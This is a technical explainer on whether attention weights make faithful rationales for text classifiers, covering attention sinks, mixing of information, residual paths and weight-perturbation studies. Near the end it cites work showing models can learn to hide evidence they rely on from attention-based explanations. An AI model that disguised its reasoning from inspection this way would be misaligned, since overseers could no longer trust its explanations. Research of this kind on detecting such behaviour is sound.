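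On e-SNLI, the methods that agreed better with annotators also changed more predictions. This is compatible with the near-zero correlations, which compare different texts under one method rather than different methods over a whole dataset. When the models learn the task properly, the words that people mark in a short sentence pair tend to matter to the models too, so a method that finds more of them will usually change more predictions on average. Fayyaz and colleagues found exceptions when they also asked the models to list the important words themselves. On medical biographies, Llama 3's lists agreed with the annotators better than the best gradient method did (an F1 score of 60 against 47), yet masking the listed words changed fewer predictions (16% against 19%).

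In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) likewise asked models to list the important words. They compared the lists with two gradient-based methods but not with attention. On English review sentences, most lists agreed moderately well with human highlights (a kappa of .4 to .6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On claims about climate change, kappa was only .12 to .24.

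When Brandl and Eberle masked words in news articles about forced labor, the models' own lists lowered the probability of the correct answer faster than the gradient-based rankings did. That comparison favors the lists, because they ordered the listed words by testing which ones changed the prediction most, while the gradient-based rankings were ordered only by the methods' own scores. The gradient-based methods also ranked every token in the prompt, and often put the start-of-text marker at the top. A model may need that marker to work normally, so a high score for it can be faithful, but a reader learns nothing about forced labor from it.

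## Why a highly attended word may not drive the prediction

The most attended words are sometimes much better rationales than randomly chosen words and sometimes no better, even within one model. The attention weights are part of the computation that produces the prediction, but a word's effect also depends on what the weighted vector contains and how the rest of the model uses it.

### The weight falls on a mixture of words

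Suppose a text has two words. The first position gets an attention weight of .1 and the second gets .9. The vector at the first position comes entirely from word 1, but so does 70% of the vector at the second position. Word 1's share of the weighted sum is then

$$.1 \times 1 + .9 \times .7 = .1 + .63 = .73$$

and word 2's share is .27. With k set to 1, top-k attention selects word 2, although word 1 supplied nearly three times as much of the sum.

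Real vectors don't divide so neatly, but Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated such shares for BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. For each position and layer, they calculated how much a small change in each input token would change the vector, then scaled the results to sum to 1. They used 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens.

| After layer | Median share from the position's own token | Positions where another token contributes most |
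|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If all 58 tokens contributed equally to a position, each would account for 1.7%. After the last layer, the position's own token still contributes about six times that much, and most of the rest comes from nearby words. A highly attended position in BERT is therefore often in the right part of the text, even when its own word is not the one that matters.

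Brunner and colleagues also report a result that supports treating attention weights as weights on words. They trained a linear map from BERT's last-layer vectors back to the input tokens, and it identified the right token within the sentence 93% of the time. But even when a vector can be matched to its own word, the classifier may be using information in it that came from other words. Their BERT also hadn't been trained on a classification task, and such training could change how much of the information in each vector comes from its own word.

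In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) found that the internal vectors of trained recurrent and transformer classifiers strongly mix information from different words. They scored how evenly the words influenced each vector, from 0 for a single word to 1 for equal influence from all words. With ordinary attention, the average scores ranged from .48 to .93. Attention also correlated better with the importance of the internal vectors than with the importance of the words at the same positions.

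Sparse attention, which sets many weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of positions, may not fix this. On film reviews, Meister and colleagues found that the sparser they made the attention, the less it correlated with the importance of the words. They suggest that sparse attention may lead the encoder to spread information over different vectors, but they consider their analysis preliminary.

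Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders helps check whether the mixing of information between words is the main problem. If it is, attention should be more reliable in an encoder that doesn't mix, such as the simplest one they tested.

### A large weight can multiply a vector with little effect

Attention can mislead even when each vector contains only its own word. In the simple classifier, the class score before the final conversion to a probability is

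$$\theta \cdot c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \, (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

A word's contribution to the class score is its attention weight times $\theta \cdot h_t$, which is how much the word's vector adds to the score per unit of weight. Suppose "film" has a weight of .8 and an effect of .1 per unit, while "dull" has a weight of .2 and an effect of 3.0. Their contributions are .08 and .60, so "dull" contributes more than seven times as much with a quarter of the weight. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* shows that the output of a one-layer transformer classifier is also exactly a sum of such contributions, averaged over the heads.

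In a full transformer, each head first transforms the vectors that it adds up. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{i,j} \, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector from position $j$. They propose measuring a position's contribution by the length of the vector that the head adds, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of by the weight alone.

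In BERT, the length of $f(x_j)$ typically varies by about 22% around the average within a head. That is enough to change the order of words with similar attention weights, but not of words whose weights differ greatly. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of .75 between rarity and length, while rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (.06). BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words like "the" mainly by making their vectors shorter, which a ranking by attention weight doesn't take into account.

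A vector's effect on the prediction depends on its direction as well as its length. If the class score depends only on a vector's first element, (1, 0) affects the score but the longer vector (0, 5) does not. The norm-based measure corrects for vectors that are too small to matter, but not for vectors that point in an irrelevant direction.

Because the output is a weighted sum, different weights can also produce the same result. Suppose three words have one-element vectors with values of 0, 1 and 3. Weights of .2, .7 and .1 give .7 + .3 = 1.0. Weights of .6, .1 and .3 also give .1 + .9 = 1.0. Everything later in the model would be identical, but the most attended word would change from the second to the first.

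Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same output in any transformer head once the text is long enough. Each head in BERT works with vectors of 64 elements. If a text has more than 65 tokens, some of the vectors are combinations of others, and in general infinitely many sets of positive weights that sum to 1 give the same output. They therefore compute "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that cancels out in the sum. Effective attention equals ordinary attention for short texts and differs from it more as texts get longer.

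*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores the size of the key vectors. A head computes its weights from these vectors, so they limit which weights it can produce. The paper also presents transformer variants whose weights are easier to determine uniquely, with no loss of accuracy in text classification. The objection is fair, because the trained model may be unable to produce another set of weights that would give the same output. But even if the model can produce only one set, a set with a different top word would have given the same output.

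### Attention sinks

Some positions receive a lot of attention because softmax forces every head to distribute a total weight of 1, even when no word is relevant to what the head does. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark et al. (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most 128 tokens long and each with two separator tokens. If every token received equal attention, the separators would get about 1/64 of the total, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half.

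At the separators' own positions, heads put over 90% of their attention on the separators themselves, so the separators can have collected little information from the passage's words for other heads to use. Clark and colleagues think that attention to a separator works as a "no-op", which lets a head add almost nothing when its usual function does not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator. From layer 5 onward, gradients indicated that changing the attention to separators would hardly change BERT's output.

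Kobayashi and colleagues show how an attention head can put most of its weight on a token that adds little to the head's output. The more weight a head gives a separator, the shorter the separator's transformed vector tends to be (a rank correlation of -.69). For ordinary words, weight and length are almost unrelated (-.06).

In decoders, the sink is usually at the start. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after trying to run Llama 2 on long texts with only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose to 5,158. It fell to 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. The researchers think early tokens become sinks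 because almost every later position can attend to them.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that attention sinks appear even when the input is meaningless. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, 99% of heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. With random tokens as input, 91% still did.

#### Why sinks form

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing between words' vectors. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the start token. When the researchers changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the vectors at other positions changed much more if they had removed the start token. If this explanation is right, sinks should help top-k attention by keeping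 words' vectors more distinct, but they also make the weights harder to interpret.

A model with softmax attention needs a sink for at least one kind of task. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considered a model that must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. A single-layer model can do this almost without error only if it puts nearly all its weight on the start token at every position except the trigger. If the weight fell on ordinary tokens, the model could output zero only by erasing their content, which it needs at the trigger. In deeper models, a sink must appear in at least one layer. A model whose attention weights don't have to sum to 1 can solve the same task with no weight on the start token. Gu and colleagues likewise found no sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters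 with such weights.

Attention sinks arise differently in different architectures, according to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026). Models that lack one of the components that cause sinks in GPT-2 can still have them, so a correction based on one model's mechanism may fail in another.

#### Models without strong sinks

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate that can shrink a head's output toward zero, regardless of the attention weights. With the gate, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. This drop removes one source of misleading scores, but the gate adds another because it acts after the attention weights are applied. A word can have a high weight in a head whose gate is almost closed, and top-k attention would still count that weight.

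Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the effect of gating in test models of about a million parameters. But changing what the models learned to predict removed almost all of the sink. Results from models this small are little evidence about large ones, but this result is compatible with Ran-Milo's proof, in which the task creates the need for a sink.

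Rizwan and colleagues also describe Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in which 69 of the 93 layers replace softmax attention with a fixed-size running state. Only the other 24 layers have the attention weights that top-k attention normally uses. Even a ranking that averages the weights from all 24 would omit most of the layers through which words can affect one another.

#### What sinks do to a top-k list

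In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on seven tasks and examined the classification token's attention in the last layer. The separator token received the most attention on four tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences, and punctuation received the most on the other three. If top-k selection excludes special tokens but keeps punctuation, a comma or a period could therefore rank first.

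A sink on a real word is harder to spot. Suppose a decoder adds no start token and the prompt begins with "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving". If "The" receives 47% of the attention and the other words keep their ranking, the 20% rationale becomes "The, superb". "The" replaces "drags" only because it comes first. The loss is smaller in a longer rationale, since a single sink takes only one place.

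Removing the first token doesn't always remove every attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found other sinks, which appear mainly in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers. In a multilingual translation model, the sinks are language tags and punctuation, wherever they occur. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) therefore recommends keeping only content words before using the weights. For sentiment, that filter could be too strict if it also removed function words such as "not".

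*A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns against drawing conclusions only from attention between words, because attention to special tokens may also affect the output. A rationale has to leave out special tokens, but if they receive 80% of the attention in a ten-word text, the words average only 2% each. Very small differences in attention then determine which words are in the rationale.

### Information that bypasses the attention weights

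A transformer layer doesn't replace a position's vector with the output of attention. It adds that output to the vector already there, through what researchers call a residual connection. A feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, then makes a further addition. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and with $h$ for the vector at a position, one layer computes

$$z = h + \text{attention output}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = z + \mathrm{FFN}(z)$$

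A layer's attention weights describe only how that layer formed its attention output. Suppose the vector at BERT's classification token already gives a class score of 2.0 before the last layer, and attention in that layer adds 0.3. The last layer's weights help explain the 0.3 but not the 2.0, which came from words that earlier layers had processed. The feed-forward network may also strengthen or cancel what attention added, and the attention weights don't reflect this.

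Information can also take many routes through the layers. At each layer, a word's information can stay where it is or move to any other position, so a 12-layer model with 13 positions has $13^{11}$, or about 1.8 trillion, possible paths from one input word to the final vector at the classification token. Most of these paths carry almost no information, but a ranking from one layer reflects only their last steps.

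Kovaleva and colleagues tested how much the learned attention weights in a single layer matter by replacing them with equal weights for all tokens. Doing this to the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. On two other tasks, equalizing the weights in a layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A heatmap from such a layer might look informative even though the model performs about as well with equal weights.

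This experiment measured accuracy over whole datasets, so some individual predictions may have changed. Equal weights still pass information between positions, so the attention layer may be necessary even if its particular weights are not.

### Attention weights have no sign and no class

In the running example, "drags" ranked second for a positive label even though it counts against that label. Such a word could also rank first, because in the simple classifier $\theta \cdot h_t$ determines the sign of a word's contribution and the weight $a_t$ only scales it.

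*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the sign of a feature's score matches its effect on the prediction. The test removes the feature with the largest absolute score from the input. The explanation fails if the score was positive and the model becomes more confident in its prediction, or if the score was negative and the model becomes less confident. Attention weights are always positive, so attention fails whenever removing its top word raises the model's confidence.

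Liu and colleagues compared nine explanation methods on nine datasets, including two of questions about images. Methods whose scores are never negative, such as raw attention, did worst. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which supplies a sign, considerably reduced the number of failures. The researchers also found that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two other established measures don't detect these failures.

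The test covers only the top feature and the direction of the change in confidence, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. A failure means that the top word lowered confidence in the label, so a reader who took it as a reason for the label would be wrong.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* illustrates this with a text containing the words "popular" and "questionable". All the methods it compares rate "questionable" highly important, but only LIME and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input show that the word counts against a positive label. Attention ranks "popular" first, whether the scores are averages or maximums over the heads.

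Attention weights are also the same for every class. A topic classifier has a separate set of output parameters $\theta_m$ for each class $m$, but it computes the attention weights only once. Suppose "football" has a weight of .6 in a story about a club's finances, and each unit of weight adds 3 to the sports score and subtracts 1 from the business score. The word then adds 1.8 to the sports score and subtracts .6 from the business score. Top-k attention gives the same list whichever class the model predicts, so it can't explain why the label was business and not sports. Gradients and LIME can produce separate scores for each class.

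### Single scores miss repetition and combinations

Softmax divides a fixed total weight among the words, which puts repeated evidence at a disadvantage. Suppose five words in a restaurant review praise the food and each has a score of 3 before softmax, while one word about the parking has a score of 3.5. If the other words get almost no weight, each food word ends up with 0.15 and the parking word with 0.25. With k set to 1, the rationale is the parking word, even though the food words together have three quarters of the weight.

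No method that gives each word one score can show how a word's effect depends on the other words in the text. Suppose a classifier gives an empty text a .50 probability of being positive, "good" .90, "not" .40 and "not good" .10. Adding "not" to the empty text lowers the probability by .10, but adding it to "good" lowers it by .80.

An encoder can mix information from other words into a word's vector before attention weights it. If it combines "not" and "good" in the vector at "good", the output layer can predict a negative label from that vector alone. Attention may then give "good" a weight of .9 and "not" a weight of .1, which makes "good" the one-word rationale for a negative label. Jain and colleagues argue on similar grounds that weights over contextual representations reflect "unknown interactions" between tokens rather than the importance of individual tokens.

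Negation words seem to get little attention. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for BERT heads in which words such as "not", "never" and "nothing" drew attention from the whole text. They found some on one task, but the weights on these words were negligible compared with those on the special tokens. BERT may still use negation, since the information may reach the classifier through other positions.

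The full attention tables contain information about pairs of words, and top-k attention discards it. Clark and colleagues found a head in which direct objects attend most to their verbs 86.8% of the time. Such a pattern is not always useful to the model. Kovaleva and colleagues identified two heads that link words by their roles in an event, and disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any task.

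On two tasks that compare sentences, however, they found that BERT relied on another pair of heads, which gave high weights to words that occur in both sentences. A matching word, such as "Rodney", may well be the reason for the label in these tasks, but a list based on the classification token's attention might include neither mention of it.

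## What happens to the prediction when attention weights are changed

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of word importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. In their tests on recurrent classifiers, the weights often did not agree with the other measures, and very different weights often did not change the prediction. Other researchers then disputed whether these requirements are fair and ran their own experiments on changed weights.

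### Agreement with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other scores for each word. One was a gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the change in the output when they left the word out and ran the model again. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of .34 means the rankings agree on 67% of pairs.

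The table gives the average τ between attention and each score. Where a cell has several numbers, they are for different classes.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder, gradients | Recurrent encoder, leaving words out | Encoder without mixing, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (review sentences) | .34, .36 | .27, .32 | .61, .60 |
| IMDB (whole reviews) | .44, .43 | .34, .34 | .67, .68 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball, hockey) | .07, .21 | .06, .20 | .79, .75 |
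| AG News (world, business) | .36, .42 | .30, .43 | .78, .76 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | .42, .40 | .41, .45 | .75, .75 |
| CNN (questions about news) | .24 | .20 | .50 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | .31, .33, .31 | .16, .36, .34 | .59, .58, .57 |

For baseball posts, attention in the recurrent classifier agrees with gradients on just over half of word pairs, compared with about 90% in the encoder that doesn't mix information between words. This supports the view that mixing is a large part of the problem.

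Some of the improvement is built into the comparison, however. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the class score for a word's input $x_t$ is

$$\text{without mixing: } a_t\,\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \text{with mixing: } \sum_{s=1}^{T} a_s\,\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

Without mixing, a word's attention weight is a factor in its gradient, so the two tend to rise and fall together. With mixing, the gradient depends on the weights at every position the word has influenced. Leaving words out is a better check because the model recomputes its weights. Attention also agreed better with this measure in the encoder without mixing, by about .375 on average.

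Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, but a top-k rationale shows only the top-ranked words. Suppose two rankings of a ten-word sentence begin with the same two words in the same order, and order the other eight at random. Of the 45 pairs, 17 include at least one of the top two words, and the rankings agree on all of these. They agree on half of the other 28 on average, so τ averages 17/45, or .38. The SST figures are therefore compatible with near-perfect agreement on a 20% rationale, though they do not show it. The .07 for baseball posts is too low for that, unless the two scores put the less important words in roughly opposite orders.

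In a revised version of their paper, Jain and Wallace acknowledge that attention may agree well with the other scores only on the top k words. They doubt that unimportant words explain the low correlations, because gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by .20 to .25. This is a good reason to think the order of the less important words is not just noise, but it does not show how well attention finds the most important ones.

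### Whether disagreement counts against attention

A low correlation shows that two rankings differ, but not which is wrong. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2021) compared attention with LIME and four gradient-based or Shapley methods on five datasets. The average τ was .17 between attention and the other methods, and only .22 among the other methods. If disagreement with LIME discredits attention, LIME's disagreement with Integrated Gradients should also discredit one of those two methods.

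The objection is strongest for transformers. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the other methods had an average τ of .09 with one another and .16 with attention. In the LSTM classifier, the averages were .35 and .18, and the first rose to .54 on single texts. Attention therefore agrees less with the other methods than they do with one another in the kind of model that Jain and Wallace tested, but not in DistilBERT. The DistilBERT figures are for attention rollout, which did worse than simpler readings of attention in Jantsch and colleagues' tests, so another reading might have given different figures.

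Agreement between methods also depends on their settings. For the later *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, the same team increased LIME's samples per text from 250 to 1,000. In the LSTM, LIME's correlation with Integrated Gradients rose from .25 to .65 on whole film reviews but fell from .62 to .50 on review sentences.

The later paper also gives an example of how τ can poorly reflect what a reader sees. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", the six heatmaps look rather similar, and all but one highlight "technically", but their average τ is .01 because the methods order the remaining words differently.

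Neely and colleagues also question whether a single correct ranking exists. If two words contradict each other, there may be no fact about which matters more, and several rankings may be equally faithful. They conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention, which seems right for a transformer. They suggest asking people whether an explanation matches their intuition instead, but this is less convincing because it measures plausibility. Comparing the effect of removing the highest-attention words with that of removing the same number of random words avoids both problems, because it requires no second attribution method or human judge.

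### Shuffling the weights and searching for different ones

To test their other requirement, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights directly. They ran the encoder on a text and kept its vectors $h_t$. They then randomly shuffled the weights across positions and computed the new output, repeating this 100 times to get the median change in output.

In the film review with the phrase "what a waste of time", shuffling the attention weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, even when one word had received a large share of the attention. But shuffling often changed the prediction a lot for notes that indicated diabetes, probably because a few specific words reveal the diagnosis.

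Shuffling can only rearrange the weights that the model produced. Jain and Wallace therefore also searched for new weights $\tilde{a}$ that differed as much as possible from the original weights $a$ while leaving the output $\hat{y}$ almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde{a}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{a}, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\bigl(\hat{y}(\tilde{a}), \hat{y}(a)\bigr) \le \varepsilon$$

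The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for two identical sets of weights and reaches its maximum of about .69 when the sets put no weight on the same words. The total variation distance (TVD) is the change in probability when there are two classes. Jain and Wallace set ε to .01 for text classification, so the probability could change by at most one percentage point.

The search often found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum. For the "waste of time" review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at .01. Jain and Wallace argue that a heatmap is misleading if entirely different weights would have given the same prediction. A large weight on one word made such alternatives only slightly harder to find. Positive diabetes notes were again the exception.

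Jain and Wallace recognize that the model's own scoring function might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found. They also note that a prediction can have more than one good explanation, but think a model should then highlight all of them. A rationale with a fixed number of words is often too short to include them all.

### Setting the highest weights to zero

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors by their importance to the prediction. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Unlike deleting words, this leaves the text and its vectors the same. They deliberately kept the test modest, so it measures only this ranking, regardless of which words the vectors describe.

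They trained classifiers to sort questions from Yahoo Answers and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp into five or ten classes. Some models had one attention layer over all the words. Others had a final attention layer over sentences, typically ten or fewer.

Removing the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. In the few exceptions, the two weights were usually close in size. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the highest weight was 0.4 larger than the random one. In most texts, removing the highest weight left the predicted class unchanged, even in models that attended to only a few sentences.

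Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another until the predicted class changed. They compared four orders:

- random order
- attention order, with the largest weight first
- gradient order, by how strongly the probability of the predicted class responds to an increase in each weight
- the gradient multiplied by the weight

One order for removing attention weights is better than another if the predicted class changes after fewer removals. Ordering by attention weight often beat random order, but in many cases it needed more removals than ordering by gradient. In every model whose encoder mixed information across words, the number of texts in which gradient order changed the class sooner was at least 1.6 times the number in which attention order did. In 10 of these 16 models, gradient order changed the class sooner in more than half of all texts. Ordering by the gradient multiplied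 by the attention weight often did slightly better than ordering by the gradient alone.

An invented example shows why attention order can do so badly. Suppose that a classifier predicts "positive" when the weighted sum is above zero.

| Vector | Attention weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | .5 | 1 | .5 |
| drags | .3 | -2 | -.6 |
| superb | .2 | 6 | 1.2 |

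The sum is 1.1, so the label is positive. Removing words in gradient order takes out "superb" first. The remaining weights become .625 and .375, the sum falls to -.125, and the label becomes negative after one removal. Removing words in attention order takes out "film" first, which raises the sum to 1.2, and then "drags", which raises it to 6, so the label is still positive when only "superb" is left.

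In this simple classifier, the gradient for a weight is the effect per unit of weight, so both gradient orders take the sign into account. This gives them an advantage in this test, because they start with vectors that support the predicted class, and removing those changes the prediction fastest. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a fairer test for attention might count influence toward any class. Their result still matters for rationales, because readers usually take the listed words as reasons for the label.

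In recurrent models that attended to words, changing the predicted class often took a surprisingly large number of removals in every order, although these models typically processed hundreds of words. The class changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which mixes information only between close neighbors, and sooner still without any mixing. In the models without mixing, removing weights in attention order changed the class about as quickly as removing them in gradient order, or more quickly. This fits Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders, and the test does not depend on correlations between rankings.

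### Whether changed weights belong to a real model

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept Jain and Wallace's correlation results but reject the argument from changed weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters. Replacing the weights while freezing everything else creates a combination that no training process produced, so its behavior may reveal little about the trained model. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and a two-class model reduces a review to a single number, so it is not surprising that they could find another set of 179 weights that gives the same number.

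Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides one explanation of a prediction, and that an explanation does not have to be unique. But they accept that uniqueness matters under a stricter definition, in which an explanation has to show which inputs were responsible for the prediction. Under that definition, it is a problem if a model can produce the same predictions with very different attention weights. They ran four tests to find out when this happens, all with LSTM classifiers.

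#### Equal weights and new training runs

In the first test, they trained classifiers that had to give every position equal weight. The table compares these classifiers' F1 scores with those of ordinary classifiers. The last column shows results from a later test, in which they trained models to use different weights.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Trained to use different weights |
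|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | .775 | .706 | .775 |
| Anemia (hospital notes) | .938 | .899 | .942 |
| IMDB | .902 | .879 | .906 |
| SST | .831 | .822 | .823 |
| AG News | .964 | .960 | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | .942 | .934 | – |

Learned attention barely helped on the two news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded them from the other tests. They see no point in using attention as an explanation when a classifier does as well without it. One of the excluded datasets, 20 Newsgroups, had the lowest correlation among Jain and Wallace's text classification tasks.

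Neely and colleagues made the same comparison on other datasets. In their LSTM, learned attention raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on four of the five datasets and lowered it slightly on the fifth, which contains whole film reviews. In DistilBERT, it raised accuracy from 60% to 78% on one set of sentence pairs and from 77% to 87% on another, but by only one or two points on film reviews. Evidence that attention weights hardly matter in an LSTM may therefore not apply to a transformer, at least on tasks that compare two sentences.

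Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were similar across models on SST but varied a lot on notes from patients without diabetes, probably because no particular word shows that a patient does not have the disease. So finding very different weights for those notes is less impressive than it seems. A top-k rationale for such a note could also change when someone retrains the same classifier.

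#### Using the weights in a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter also took attention weights from the LSTM and used them, unchanged, in a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this classifier too. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores with four sets of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
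| Equal weights | .404 | .873 | .812 | .863 |
| Learned by the simpler classifier | .699 | .920 | .817 | .888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | .753 | .931 | .824 | .905 |
| LSTM trained to use different weights | .503 | .932 | .592 | .700 |

On all four datasets, the ordinary LSTM's weights worked better than the simpler classifier's own learned weights, though by only .007 on SST. This is good evidence that ordinary training directs attention toward useful words. But the LSTM had processed the whole text before it computed the weights, so they may also carry information from the context. A word can also be useful for predicting the label in general without being the reason for a particular prediction.

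#### Training a model to use different weights

The last test was a more realistic version of Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete new model to imitate the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimized

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_{\text{new}}, \hat{y}_{\text{old}}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(a_{\text{new}} \parallel a_{\text{old}})$$

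KL divergence is another measure of how much two sets of weights differ, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The new model uses one set of parameters for all texts, so its attention weights can't be optimized separately for each text.

On each of the four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model whose attention weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of at least .4 from the original model's and whose F1 score was within .01 of it. But pushing the weights further from the original usually made the predictions less similar too. In one IMDB review with the words "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's search put all the weight on a single arbitrary token, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's model still spread noticeable weight over several words. SST was the exception, since the weights there could change almost without limit without making the predictions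 less similar.

The new models' weights were poor guides for the simpler classifier on every dataset except Anemia, where they were also closer to the originals. On IMDB, the new model had an F1 score of .905, as good as the original LSTM, but its weights reduced the simpler classifier's score to .700. Two models can therefore predict equally well while only one has weights that point to useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as support for ordinary attention. The result also means that a classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that its attention weights make a good rationale.

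*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) raises two doubts about this test. First, a model that has to copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, will probably learn similar patterns and therefore similar weights, so the test may underestimate how much attention can vary. Second, nobody can tell whether very different weights are misleading or provide another good explanation without knowing which explanations are reasonable for the dataset.

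Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that models can learn to put little attention on words they still rely on, with little loss of accuracy. A top-k rationale from such a model could leave out the model's most important evidence, so a word's absence from the rationale does not show that the model did not use it.

### How the results differ between tasks

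Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the work that followed these papers. They found that researchers often based general claims on one or two tasks and used different models, which makes the results hard to compare. Few of the studies examined models with several attention heads.

The choice of task seems to explain part of the disagreement. Bibal and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Vashishth and colleagues, who altered the learned attention weights in several kinds of model. When the input was a single text, as in sentiment classification, attention acted as a simple gate, and its weights did not explain the prediction. In translation and in tasks that compare two texts, altering the weights made performance much worse, and attention matched other importance scores more closely.

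*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) gives some support to this distinction. It reports that extending Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training to question answering and sentence-pair tasks did not produce clearly different weights. Such weights may still exist, but the result suggests that the freedom to change weights that Jain and Wallace found in two-class tasks may be smaller where one text determines what the model needs from another.

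Attention helped Neely and colleagues' LSTM only slightly on sentence pairs, which seems to conflict with this. But their LSTM computed attention over each sentence separately, without using the other sentence to decide what was relevant, so in that respect it treated a pair as two single texts.

The review by Bibal and colleagues also reports an objection to both sides. Grimsley and colleagues argued in 2020 that the link between attention and the output cannot be isolated from the rest of the model, so the weights alone cannot be a causal explanation. Two years after the review, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

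### Raising attention in language models

Most of these experiments used older classifiers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights in four decoders: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two versions of Llama 3.2. Before softmax, they added a constant to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all layers and heads. They had found signs that these tokens help some models use earlier context, and wanted to test whether more attention to them would help further.

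At the largest setting, attention to function words rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in the smaller Llama model. The extra attention helped little or not at all. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points over short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points over longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The larger Llama model got worse by up to 5 points.

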